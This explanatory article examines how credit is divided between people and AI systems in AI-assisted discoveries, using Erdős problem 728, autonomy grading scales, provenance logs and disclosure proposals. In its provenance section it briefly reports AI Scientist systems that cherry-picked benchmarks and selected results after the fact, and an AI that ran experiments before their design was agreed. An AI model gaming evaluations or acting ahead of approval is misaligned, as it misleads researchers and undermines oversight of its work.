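# Attributing credit between humans and AI in AI-assisted discoveries

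## What is being divided when a discovery involves AI

Attributing credit for an AI-assisted discovery means working out what each person and AI system contributed to the result, and what recognition each contribution deserves. Scientists have long had to divide credit among supervisors, students, collaborators and the builders of instruments. The problem changed in the 2020s, when language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) began to propose hypotheses, write proofs and analyse data, and companies began to announce results as discoveries by their AI.

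In an invented example, a chemist wants a better solid electrolyte, the material that carries lithium ions through a battery with no liquid in it. She decides it must survive moist air and asks an AI model for candidates. The model returns forty formulas. She rejects thirty-seven she thinks nobody could make and gives the other three to a student. He fails twice with one of them, changes the furnace schedule, and gets a compound that conducts well and survives moist air. Who discovered the compound?

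The formula was one of forty the model produced, the chemist never thought of it, and the student made the substance on instruction. Two people can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about who deserves credit, because they disagree about which part of the work was the discovery.

### Agents, scaffolds and human direction

"The model" in this story could be a language model answering a single prompt, but in 2026 it is often an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it takes many steps without a new human prompt. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list the usual parts: literature search, code execution, several agents in different roles (usually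 including a critic), a shared notebook and, in a minority of systems, control of laboratory hardware.

People design the scaffold, so it counts as a human contribution, but how much it contributes is hard to judge. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success and the scaffold for 1.5%. These figures only reflect differences between the systems compared, so a feature that every scaffold shared would explain none of the variance, even if the agents would do much worse without it.

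Human direction means the choices people make to steer the work: the problem, the method, hints, resources, when to stop and which output to keep. Autonomy is the degree to which the AI system itself makes those choices during the work. Most AI agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, wants autonomy reported separately from capability and from the importance of the result, since a closely directed system may find something important and a highly autonomous one may produce trivial results.

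Autonomy also varies within a single project, so one label for the whole project can hide differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open mathematics model, rates the AI's autonomy in each task on a five-step scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached step four, where the AI plans and executes within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm was at step two and never went above step three.

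Establishing who made which choice requires a provenance log, a time-stamped record of prompts, outputs, sources, edits and decisions. The chemist's log would include all forty formulas, her thirty-seven deletions and the student's furnace settings. King warns that without such a record, it may be impossible to tell a machine's discovery from a human discovery that an AI system has reworded.

### The stages of a discovery

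A discovery breaks into seven stages, although real projects loop back through them.

| Stage | In the chemist's case |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The chemist decides to look for a solid electrolyte |
| Representing it | She turns "better" into two requirements: high conductivity and survival in moist air |
| Generating candidates | The model lists forty formulas |
| Recognising a good one | The chemist keeps three |
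| Verifying it | The student makes the compound and measures it |
| Explaining it | Nobody yet knows why it resists moisture |
| Getting it accepted | The chemist publishes, answers reviewers and waits for other laboratories to repeat the work |

People still choose most of the problems. Bisht and colleagues reviewed prominent successes, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures. In each case, human researchers had specified the problem, supplied the dataset and set the criteria for success. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a research agent that can pursue an open-ended objective for hours, but someone has to give it the objective and a dataset. The clearest exceptions come from computing. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes how Sakana's AI Scientist generates its own ideas for machine-learning experiments, though people picked the field. AI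 tools also influence which problems people choose. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics under study by 4.63%. They suspect that researchers move towards questions with plenty of data and an easy measure of success.

Representing the problem is easy to overlook because it happens before the system starts. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found a faster way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices. The blogger tarun360, in *AI discovers "X"*, points out that people had first recast the search as a continuous optimisation problem, and that two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao, had suggested open problems and advised on how to pose them. He compares this with the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kenneth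 Appel and Wolfgang Haken broke the problem into pieces that a computer could handle. The comparison works well for this stage but less well for the next, since Appel and Haken's program checked cases, while AlphaEvolve's language models proposed loss functions and other heuristics.

AI systems do most of the work of generating candidates. A single Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours, reads 1,500 papers on average and executes 42,000 lines of code. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, worry that hypotheses are now produced faster than anyone can check them. These hypotheses may also lack variety. When Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-writing tasks from two natural sciences to 12 leading models from four providers, the answers converged in meaning. If all 12 would have given the chemist much the same list, the model she used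 has a weaker claim to special credit for it.

Humans and AI can share the work of recognising a good candidate. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a project in which a team gave 700 open problems to a mathematics agent called Aletheia. The agent narrowed the candidates by checking arguments and searching the literature, and human experts then judged what was correct and new. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a case in which AI did more of the selection. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 examples, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling, and one agent flagged a repeating pattern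 beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. People chose the enzyme and the database but left the agents to work out what counted as "interesting".

Who verifies a result depends heavily on the field. In mathematics, a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, passes or fails within seconds. For a material like the chemist's, Bisht and colleagues note, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, and making the material can take months. Laboratory checking therefore still falls mostly to people. Robin, an agent system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, comes close to the invented case. Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη* reports that Robin read the literature, selected candidate molecules for dry age-related macular degeneration and designed experiments, and that researchers then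 carried these out and fed the results back. Robots have taken over some of this laboratory work. Jedlička describes ChemAgents, a language model coupled to a robotic chemistry platform, which analysed data from 100 automated experiments in a search for metal catalysts.

Biologists criticised the Anthropic announcement for lacking an explanation. In a widely shared post, which Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises from MIT Technology Review, one biologist wrote that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is finding out what the system does. Anthropic's researchers had not yet found that out. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) had made the general point earlier: if an oracle predicted every experiment correctly, scientists would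 still want to know how it did so. The history of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, gives the biologists some support. The 2020 Nobel Prize went to the people who turned CRISPR into a tool, not to those who first noticed its repeats, though somebody did have to notice them.

AI systems can now produce readable papers, but getting a result accepted takes more than that. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers at one AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience, without knowing who had written them. However, Carl had varying amounts of human help, and people have to defend, correct or withdraw a paper once it is published.

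A common working arrangement in mathematics and machine learning covers several stages at once. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, describes a researcher who arrives with an idea, a record of failed attempts and a plan, then lets an agent run for hours or days while reading its reports and correcting its course. Jedlička concludes that with such systems the human role can shrink to little more than defining the objective, prompting and supervising. Bisht and colleagues call many of the same systems co-scientists, because people keep at least one essential task. They disagree less about what happened than about how much defining the objective should count. In the chemist's case it may count for a great deal, since her requirement that the material survive moist air could have ruled out most of the obvious answers before the model produced anything.

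### Five things that people call credit

Much of the quarrelling over AI discoveries comes from using one word for five things.

Priority is credit for being first to reach or publish a result. Suppose a group in Warsaw made the chemist's compound last year and never wrote it up. The Warsaw group reached the result first, the chemist may publish it first, and neither fact has anything to do with how clever anyone was. Anthropic faced a dispute of this kind within days of its announcement. Scripps News reports that the Copenhagen biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his unpublished research described the same viral signatures.

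Praise for skill is a separate matter. The student who rescued a failing synthesis deserves plenty of it, even though the Warsaw group had a head start and he has no claim to the idea of the compound. People who build a tool can also be praised. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry honoured Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, the developers of the protein-predicting system AlphaFold. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can itself count as a discoverer. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view that a discoverer must have capacities such as understanding.

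Accountability is the duty to answer for the work when something turns out to be wrong. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI research agents cannot bear moral responsibility, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the result. The chemist is therefore accountable for the formula even if the model came up with it entirely on its own.

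Ownership and money follow still other rules. US patent law requires a human inventor, as R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* explains, so the model can't be named on the patent, whatever it did. The chemist's university may own that patent through her employment contract, even though no administrator took part in the research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that without a structured way to set out who contributed what, credit and financial reward may be concentrated unfairly among a few.

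The last thing is evidence about what AI can do. It is not a reward for anybody, but many readers of an announcement want it. Investors may have been among them in September, when shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic's news. The chemist's deletions matter a great deal here. If forty formulas drawn at random would also have contained a good one, and she picked it out by judging what a laboratory can make, then the case is poor evidence of the model's ability, even though the formula came from the model first. Conversely, a system that reached the Warsaw compound with no access to the Warsaw group's work would have shown impressive ability, even though it would earn no priority over that group.

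Of these five, priority and praise are credit in the strict sense, meaning recognition for a contribution to a discovery. The other three are better called accountability, ownership and evidence about AI than credit.

### How other people's work gets in

Some people contributed to the chemist's compound only by writing text that the model was trained on, and have never heard of her. During training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The model can then use much of what the text contained, but it has no list of sources. King observes that models take in human knowledge together with its assumptions, fashions and omissions. The chemist cannot tell from the formula alone whether the model combined existing knowledge in a new way or reproduced a formula from somebody's thesis.

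Ideas can also reach the AI through the prompt, which includes whatever people type or attach, such as hints, failed attempts and unpublished data. A sentence that the writer considers background may contain the decisive idea.

Search brings in outside work during the run and is easier to trace, because the scaffold can log each document it fetches. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a case in which much depended on such a document. The historian Mark Humphries used the model GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the artist of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and located his travel journal, and Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the travel descriptions. A doctoral student had already cited the journal in a 2014 dissertation, and so had done part of the work.

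Three of the seven discoveries in the Kosmos report match findings from manuscripts, some preprinted and some unpublished, that the system did not access at runtime. The system therefore did not get these findings through search, but some of the preprints may have been in its training text.

Anyone dividing the credit can start with what the AI did according to the published claim, then examine the record of who did what. People may keep that record well, badly or not at all, and it can stay contested even in public view, as in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. Because the record of a run starts after some human choices have already been built in, those choices need a separate search. The next steps are to look for earlier published work, then for unpublished work that may have reached the model. Where possible, one can also remove a contributor and run the work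 again. It makes sense to compute shares, or to decide who belongs on the paper and the patent, only after these steps. The hardest question is whether the AI's autonomy or human direction produced the result, and it can remain open even after the credit has been divided fairly.

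## Stating how much of the work the AI is said to have done

"AI discovers new battery material" and "Chemists find new battery material with AI's help" would both be fair headlines for the chemist's compound. No evidence could show that either is wrong, because neither specifies which part of the work the AI did. But anyone with the provenance log can check the more specific claim that the AI produced the formula and a person picked it out of forty. That claim would be false if the log showed that the student suggested the formula.

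Several groups have proposed scales that turn vague claims about how much of the work an AI did into claims people can check. The scales measure different things, so the same work can score high on one and low on another.

### Google DeepMind's letters and numbers

The clearest criteria come from mathematics. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) graded the results of Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that attempted 700 open problems. Each result gets a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. They borrowed the idea of levels from self-driving cars and consulted eleven mathematicians outside the team.

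| Grade | Criterion |
|---|---|
| H: primarily human | People produced the core mathematics. Any AI contribution is minor, such as a literature search, a basic calculation or a routine proof that the author could have supplied |
| C: human–AI collaboration | People and AI both contributed in an essential way |
| A: essentially autonomous | AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention |
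| 0: negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad contest or a PhD student's exercise |
| 1: minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
| 2: publication grade | Publishable in a reputable peer-reviewed research journal |
| 3: major advance | At the highest level of typical human results, and published in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a whole generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

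Aletheia's best autonomous result was a paper on eigenweights, which are constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. People posed the questions and wrote the paper, but Aletheia supplied all the mathematics, and Feng and colleagues grade the paper A2. They give C2 to a paper on networks, for which Aletheia outlined a strategy that two mathematicians turned into a proof.

The letter H is more debatable. One paper graded H2, on algorithms for decision-making under uncertainty, includes a bound that Aletheia improved. Feng and colleagues say that the human authors could have done the AI's part themselves, and that Aletheia's bound was the best that any person or AI had found. The mathematicians already had a bound good enough for their purpose, which may explain the grade, but another grader could reasonably have chosen C.

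Feng and colleagues also discuss cases where talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own. They would grade this H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. The letter therefore records who supplied the core content, regardless of whose involvement the project depended on.

### Scales that grade the whole workflow

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, has a five-level scale based on who controls and checks the work. At L0 people do everything, using ordinary digital tools at most. At L1 people organise the research but use AI for limited tasks such as summarising papers. At L2 the AI does substantial parts of the research, including writing code and running analyses, while people check its output and decide what to accept. At L3 the AI leads the planning, execution, validation and revision,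 while people supervise and handle exceptions. At L4 the AI would carry out research from start to finish, without depending on people for routine progress.

The boundary between L2 and L3 matters most in practice. A system that goes from idea to finished manuscript is still at L2 if people routinely have to verify its results before anyone can rely on them. The survey therefore places Sakana's AI Scientist at L2. It treats L4 as a theoretical upper limit that no current system comes near.

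By this test, the eigenweights paper would probably also be L2, since people posed each question and took responsibility for the finished paper. Yet it has the highest letter on Google DeepMind's scale. Both grades can be right, because the letter depends on where the mathematics came from and the L number on who ran the research. A reader told only that the work was "highly autonomous" cannot tell which of these is meant.

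Numbered levels also cause confusion, because the same number means different things in different frameworks. At level 4 in *The Agentic Researcher*, a person still provides the idea and an outline plan, whereas in *ZGCM-1* the AI does the planning. At King's level 4, the system formulates its own subsidiary questions and runs the experiments within a broad domain. Feng and colleagues use 4 to mean a landmark breakthrough, regardless of the AI's autonomy. King wants the field to adopt a single framework to replace the several overlapping ones, but so far his own six levels have added another. A position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, offers four named levels: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. Names are harder to mix up than numbers, but people can still disagree about when an assistant becomes a collaborator.

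### What the Erdős wiki counts

The largest public attempt to grade AI's contributions concerns the more than a thousand problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom collects the problems on a website, and Terence Tao started a community wiki to track what AI has contributed. In early 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a language model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

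Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) later counted the wiki's entries for *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote. They accessed the page on 4 September 2026, but its editors had stopped updating it by then, and its latest data were from 30 June.

| Wiki category | Problems | Entries | Human involvement | Earlier literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | "Non-significant" | Nobody found comparable work |
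| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | "Non-significant" | People found comparable work afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | "Non-significant" | People knew of comparable work beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | "Significant" | Varies |

The wiki has separate categories for literature search (77 problems), formalisation in a language such as Lean (184), rewriting (9) and computation (3).

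The counts of 57 for AI alone and 116 for collaboration cannot be compared directly, because the standalone category excludes problems with comparable earlier literature, while the collaboration category includes them. The three categories with "non-significant" human involvement total 124 entries, against 132 for collaboration, so the two are nearly level on this measure.

Neither comparison measures how often AI succeeds. Jiang and colleagues point out that the wiki's contributors chose what to list and did not record how many problems were attempted. The categories overlap, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. An entry can also change category when someone finds earlier work.

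The words "significant" and "non-significant" come from the wiki, and the survey gives no threshold for them. Someone therefore has to decide whether, for example, telling an AI that it has answered the wrong version of a question counts as significant involvement. This question came up in January 2026 with Erdős problem 728.

### Erdős problem 728

The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. The website's statement of the problem was vague. Without further restrictions on a and b, it is easy to find examples with very large gaps, and it was unclear which version Erdős had intended.

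*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had used it to produce a proof in Lean. Other people on an online forum pointed out that the problem was vaguely stated. They agreed to call the proof a partial result and identified the version of the problem that a full solution should settle.

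On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be adapted to that version. The reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second proof. It shows that the gap can lie between any two chosen multiples of log n for infinitely many n, even when a and b both stay between fixed fractions of n.

People then mistakenly thought that the second proof relied on a mathematical observation from a human, which would have meant that the AI systems had not solved the problem autonomously. Barreto explained that nobody had supplied one, and Tao vouched that the result was autonomous. The forum came to regard 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully resolved on its own.

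Under the wiki's definitions, the correction determined whether the result counted as a collaboration or a standalone result, although the proof had not changed. The classification depended on what someone had typed into a prompt, which no one could have determined from the Lean file.

Even in the corrected story, people gave the model some direction. They decided what the problem was after seeing the first answer, and Barreto then pointed the model at the version they had chosen. The forum treated this as clarifying the question, which seems reasonable. The result would probably still get an A on Google DeepMind's scale, which allows people to pose the question. A stricter grader could object that finding the right version is part of solving a vague problem.

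The proof reduces the question to whether one binomial coefficient divides another, then considers each prime separately. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For instance, 5 + 5 in binary produces two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof shows that some values of m produce enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

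Carl Pomerance had used similar methods in a 2015 paper. When forum members asked him about the new proof, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument and adding a lemma, which the AI's proof turned out to use too. He then wrote it up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes 728 as an open but minor problem that was solved with known methods. A1 therefore looks about right, although a strict grader could choose A0.

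AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within the next five days. People then noticed that modifications of the 728 argument solved both, so a tally of solved problems can count one idea three times.

### What the grades leave out, and who gives them

A single letter has to cover stages of work that may have gone very differently. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim by Erdős about points in the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) states that AI solved the problem with no human intervention after its training, apart from being given the problem. It adds that mathematicians significantly improved the AI's proof, which was already valid. The original proof deserves an A, but the improved version looks more like a C, and "no human intervention" is misleading about that version even though it is true of the original.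 *ZGCM-1* avoids this problem by rating each task separately.

Significance is hard to grade for a different reason: few people are qualified to do it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. It makes exceptions for three, including the unit distance conjecture. Feng and colleagues had written only months earlier that no autonomous result they knew of came close to a major advance, but the disproof of that conjecture has since made their remark out of date. *FrontierMath Erdős* also warns that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. Their judgment therefore comes after the result has made headlines.

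People who claim a result also tend to grade it themselves. The *ZGCM-1* levels come from the project's core contributors, and Feng and colleagues graded Aletheia's results while working for the company that built it. They are candid about the weaknesses of those results, but their grades still show how easily errors slip in. They list Erdős problem 935 as an A0 solution in one passage and as a rediscovery, a category for which they claim no novelty, in another.

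Mathematicians, like AI companies, have an incentive to exaggerate, because they can gain publicity by overstating what AI contributed to their own papers, as Feng and colleagues observe. Claimants can also withhold facts that a grader needs. When OpenAI submitted answers to FirstProof, a set of ten research problems released in February 2026, it acknowledged that people had guided the AI but, according to Feng and colleagues, did not disclose how. These researchers work for a competitor, but if they are right, outsiders could not tell whether the work deserved an A or a C.

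Other people can also drop a careful grade's qualifications when they repeat it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes the eigenweights research as done "completely independently by Aletheia", from understanding the problem to the final calculations. In the original account, people asked about one family of mathematical groups, saw that the answer was correct, and then asked about two more. They had found the opportunity while testing models on a wider collection of research problems, most of which Aletheia made no progress on. The A2 grade is compatible with this history, but few readers would expect it from the phrase "completely independently".

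### Why use a coarse scale at all?

One answer is that finer grades would cause more arguments and add little information. Feng and colleagues made level 2 wide enough to include the vast majority of papers that professional mathematicians write, because they saw no other way to avoid disputes about the worth of human research. They accept this drawback, and warn the public not to take a C2 or an A2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

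A public scale also helps people see which facts matter in a dispute. The forum could resolve the confusion over 728 because its members agreed that a human observation would make the result non-autonomous, so they only had to find out whether there had been one. Including a lowest level also makes results harder to oversell. Feng and colleagues put three of their four new Erdős solutions at level 0, a rating that a press release would not normally give to the answer to a question that had been open for decades.

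These are good reasons to publish a grade, and a rough public grade is much better than "AI discovered X". The objections above mostly apply to publishing the grade alone. A claimant can answer them by putting a short statement of the facts next to it.

### A model claim statement

The statement should first name the exact result, the AI system and version, the people who ran it and the dates. It can then go through the seven stages of a discovery. Jiang and colleagues list human contributions that a record should cover, including supplying definitions, choosing between branches, checking earlier work and writing the text. All of these fit into the stages. The right-hand column below shows the completed statement for problem 728, using Sothanaphan's account.

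| Stage | What to state | Erdős problem 728 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who posed it, and who decided to give it to the AI | Erdős and three co-authors published it. Barreto gave it to the AI |
| Representing it | Who fixed the exact question, and whether they did so before or after seeing any output | Forum members identified the version that counted, after the first output |
| Generating candidates | What the AI produced, and every idea, hint or document that people supplied | GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the argument and Aristotle the Lean proof. Barreto says that no human observation went in |
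| Recognising a good one | Who chose the output, and how many attempts failed | Forum members judged the first proof partial, and Barreto asked for an upgrade. The account gives no number of failed attempts |
| Verifying it | What a machine checked, and what people checked | Lean checked the proof. People judged whether it answered the intended question |
| Explaining it | Who made the result understandable | Boris Alexeev simplified the proof by running Aristotle again. Sothanaphan wrote a readable version with substantial help from ChatGPT |
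| Getting it accepted | Who searched for earlier work, who vouched for the claim and who answers for errors | A forum member searched the literature and found no earlier solution. Tao vouched for the autonomy. Sothanaphan checked the write-up by hand |

A human–AI interaction card, which summarises the prompts and outputs, can accompany the statement as evidence. The statement ends with the grade, the scale, the grader's name, any stake the grader has in the result, and the findings that would change the grade. For problem 728, the ending could read: "This result is graded autonomy A, significance 1, on Google DeepMind's scale. The grader, [name], has [no stake, or the following stake] in the result. Evidence that a person supplied an essential mathematical idea would change the A to a C. An earlier published solution would show that the result is not new."

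## Keeping a record of who did what

Sothanaphan could reconstruct the history of Erdős problem 728 because people had discussed the proof on an open forum and Barreto was available to explain what he had typed. An agent that runs overnight on a private account leaves no such record unless somebody sets up a provenance log before it starts.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that software has to write this log automatically during the work. If an agent tries 10,000 configurations in a night, nobody can write an accurate account of them the next morning. Mo also cites an evaluation of two open-source AI Scientist systems that found cherry-picked benchmarks, overlap between training and test data, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. Readers of the final papers could easily have missed these faults, and the evaluators needed the logs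 and code to detect them. Some errors leave no trace in the output. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) gives the example of an AI that ran experiments before anyone had agreed on their design.

### What the log has to contain

Nine things belong in the log, roughly in the order in which they arise.

| Item | What to store | Why it matters for credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact version name, date of access, and the settings that control how randomly it picks words | Companies can change a model without telling its users, so the name alone may not identify the contributor |
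| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message | A method or a hint can sit here, where readers of the chat will not see it |
| Every human message | Full text, attachments, sender and time | Hints and corrections arrive this way |
| Retrieved sources | Each document the system fetched, in the version it read | Retrieval can look like rediscovery if nobody lists the documents |
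| Tool calls | Each search, command or program, with its output | These are the actions the system took, whatever it wrote about them |
| Intermediate and abandoned ideas | Failed attempts and rejected candidates, with the name of whoever dropped them | A success after two failures and a success after two thousand are different evidence about the AI |
| Human edits | The text or code before and after, and the editor's name | An edit can turn an autonomous result into a collaboration |
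| Restarts | When, by whom, and what carried over from the earlier session | Restarting is often a human judgment that the work had gone wrong |
| Final selection | All the candidates on offer, the choice, the chooser and the reason | The chemist's thirty-seven deletions would go here |

Abandoned ideas and restarts are the easiest to lose, because they leave nothing in the finished work. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) defines the output of a discovery as both the new knowledge and a record of the alternatives, failed formulations and revisions that led to it. Without that record, a person could run one prompt ten times and publish only the log of the tenth run. The log would be accurate, but readers would think the system far more reliable than it is.

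Each entry should also record separately who made it and who had the idea. If the student pastes in a formula from his professor's email, the log will show the student's name and the time. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), a proposal for shared mathematical records, keeps one field for who performed an action and another for who wrote any imported material, because a timestamp shows where an item came from but does not establish who wrote it.

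### Linking the entries with PROV

A chronological list does not show which entries contributed to others, but PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a way to record those links. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) calls PROV the most important general framework for provenance.

PROV uses three kinds of thing. An entity is an object such as a prompt, a formula or a sample of material. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity, which is a much wider meaning than "a language model in a loop". Arrows with standard names connect them. Part of the chemist's graph would look like this:

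- list of forty formulas → *wasGeneratedBy* → model run
- model run → *used* → chemist's prompt
- model run → *wasAssociatedWith* → AI model
- shortlist of three → *wasGeneratedBy* → sorting
- sorting → *used* → list of forty formulas
- sorting → *wasAssociatedWith* → chemist
- compound → *wasGeneratedBy* → third synthesis
- third synthesis → *used* → shortlist of three, and new furnace schedule
- third synthesis → *wasAssociatedWith* → student

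Anyone who follows the arrows back from the compound will reach the student, then the chemist, then the model and the prompt. A computer can do the same with a graph of a million arrows and list everything upstream of a result.

The standard is deliberately general, which makes it less useful for dividing credit. The *used* arrow looks the same whether the prompt contained a decisive hint or a greeting. PROV also has no built-in terms for suggesting a method or rejecting a candidate. Its definition of an agent can also mislead, because listing an AI model as an agent records what the model did but does not make it answerable for the result in Pennock's sense.

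### CreditMap

*CreditMap* (Bansal and Gangwani, ICML 2026) extends PROV with nine AI-specific contribution roles that are compatible with CRediT, the standard list of authorship roles for people. Its software sits between the researcher and the language model and logs each call, so nobody has to fill in a form. This adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per event.

The system also uses a hash chain to make later tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and there is no practical way to find another text with the same one. Each entry in the ledger includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 17 is a hint from the chemist and entry 18 is the model's list. If she later deletes the hint, the hash stored in entry 18 will no longer match the entry before it. She could replace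 that stored hash, but doing so would change entry 18's own hash, so entry 19 would stop matching, and so on to the end of the ledger.

But if she controls the whole file, she can recalculate every entry in seconds. The chain protects against this only if someone else, such as a journal or a public repository, already holds a copy of the latest hash. It also can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written, or that a conversation was never logged.

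Bansal and Gangwani evaluated CreditMap in three studies. In the first, they recorded 45 working sessions and compared CreditMap with CRediT as ways of describing them. CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, and CRediT captured 4.7. Translating a CreditMap record into CRediT lost an average of three distinctions per session.

The second study was an audit task that measured how many of 250 provenance questions with known answers could be answered from different kinds of record.

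| Record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% |
| Roles and timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT statement | 18% |
| Yes-or-no disclosure of AI use | 0% |

Adding a timeline to the roles raised the score by only four percentage points, while adding the rest of the ledger raised it by another 22. This suggests that the full entries help much more than the order of events alone. The low score for a yes-or-no disclosure, at the bottom of the table, is less informative because the test consisted of provenance questions and such a disclosure contains no provenance.

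In the third study, language models acted as reviewers. Across 192 simulated reviews with four models, CreditMap raised the perceived fairness of attribution by 3.31 standard deviations and trust by 0.55. Effects on perceived rigour, reproducibility and the overall recommendation were between 0.24 and 0.43, and Bansal and Gangwani treat these as exploratory until someone repeats the study with people. The same caution should apply to the fairness figure. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, and one about four times that size may only mean that language models reliably give high ratings to a document with a detailed attribution ledger attached.

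None of these studies tested whether a ledger helps human reviewers reach fairer decisions, whether researchers keep it running when they are in a hurry, or whether people can cheat the system. The audit task did show that a good ledger makes it possible to answer factual questions about who did what, but two reviewers who agree on all 250 answers could still divide the credit differently.

### Interaction cards and disclosure rules

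Few readers will open a ledger, so several groups have proposed shorter documents to publish with a result. Feng and colleagues, who devised Google DeepMind's grades, also proposed human–AI interaction cards, which summarize the prompts and outputs so that readers don't have to go through the whole transcript. A card for the eigenweights paper would show the follow-up questions that the phrase "completely independently" leaves out.

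A card's weakness is that its author decides which exchanges mattered. Someone who forgets a hint, or thinks it trivial, will leave it out in good faith. A card's reliability therefore depends on the complete log, which the card should cite.

Demand for disclosure in mathematics grew sharply in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Peter Woit responded in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematics should adopt a rule from experimental science. Under his proposal, anyone who uses AI agents would publish both the proof and a detailed explanation of how they used the agents, including the prompts and dates. He argues that this would help settle priority, let others copy the method, and let mathematicians treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that came from human insight.

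Later that month a more official body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study, made similar recommendations. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board, and they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians.

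AGMAI asks AI companies to publish the following for each result that the people who prompted the system do not themselves understand:

- the name of the model and the prompts
- the model's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning text it writes on the way to an answer, at least in summary
- the time taken and the estimated cost of computation
- how the AI came to work on that particular problem
- for a large batch of results, how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve

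AGMAI also strongly encourages companies to release the first outputs unedited. It says papers should go into repositories that no AI company controls and that record every later change. Although it set guidelines for testing advanced problems on models that outside mathematicians cannot use, it did not endorse the practice and asked companies to stop.

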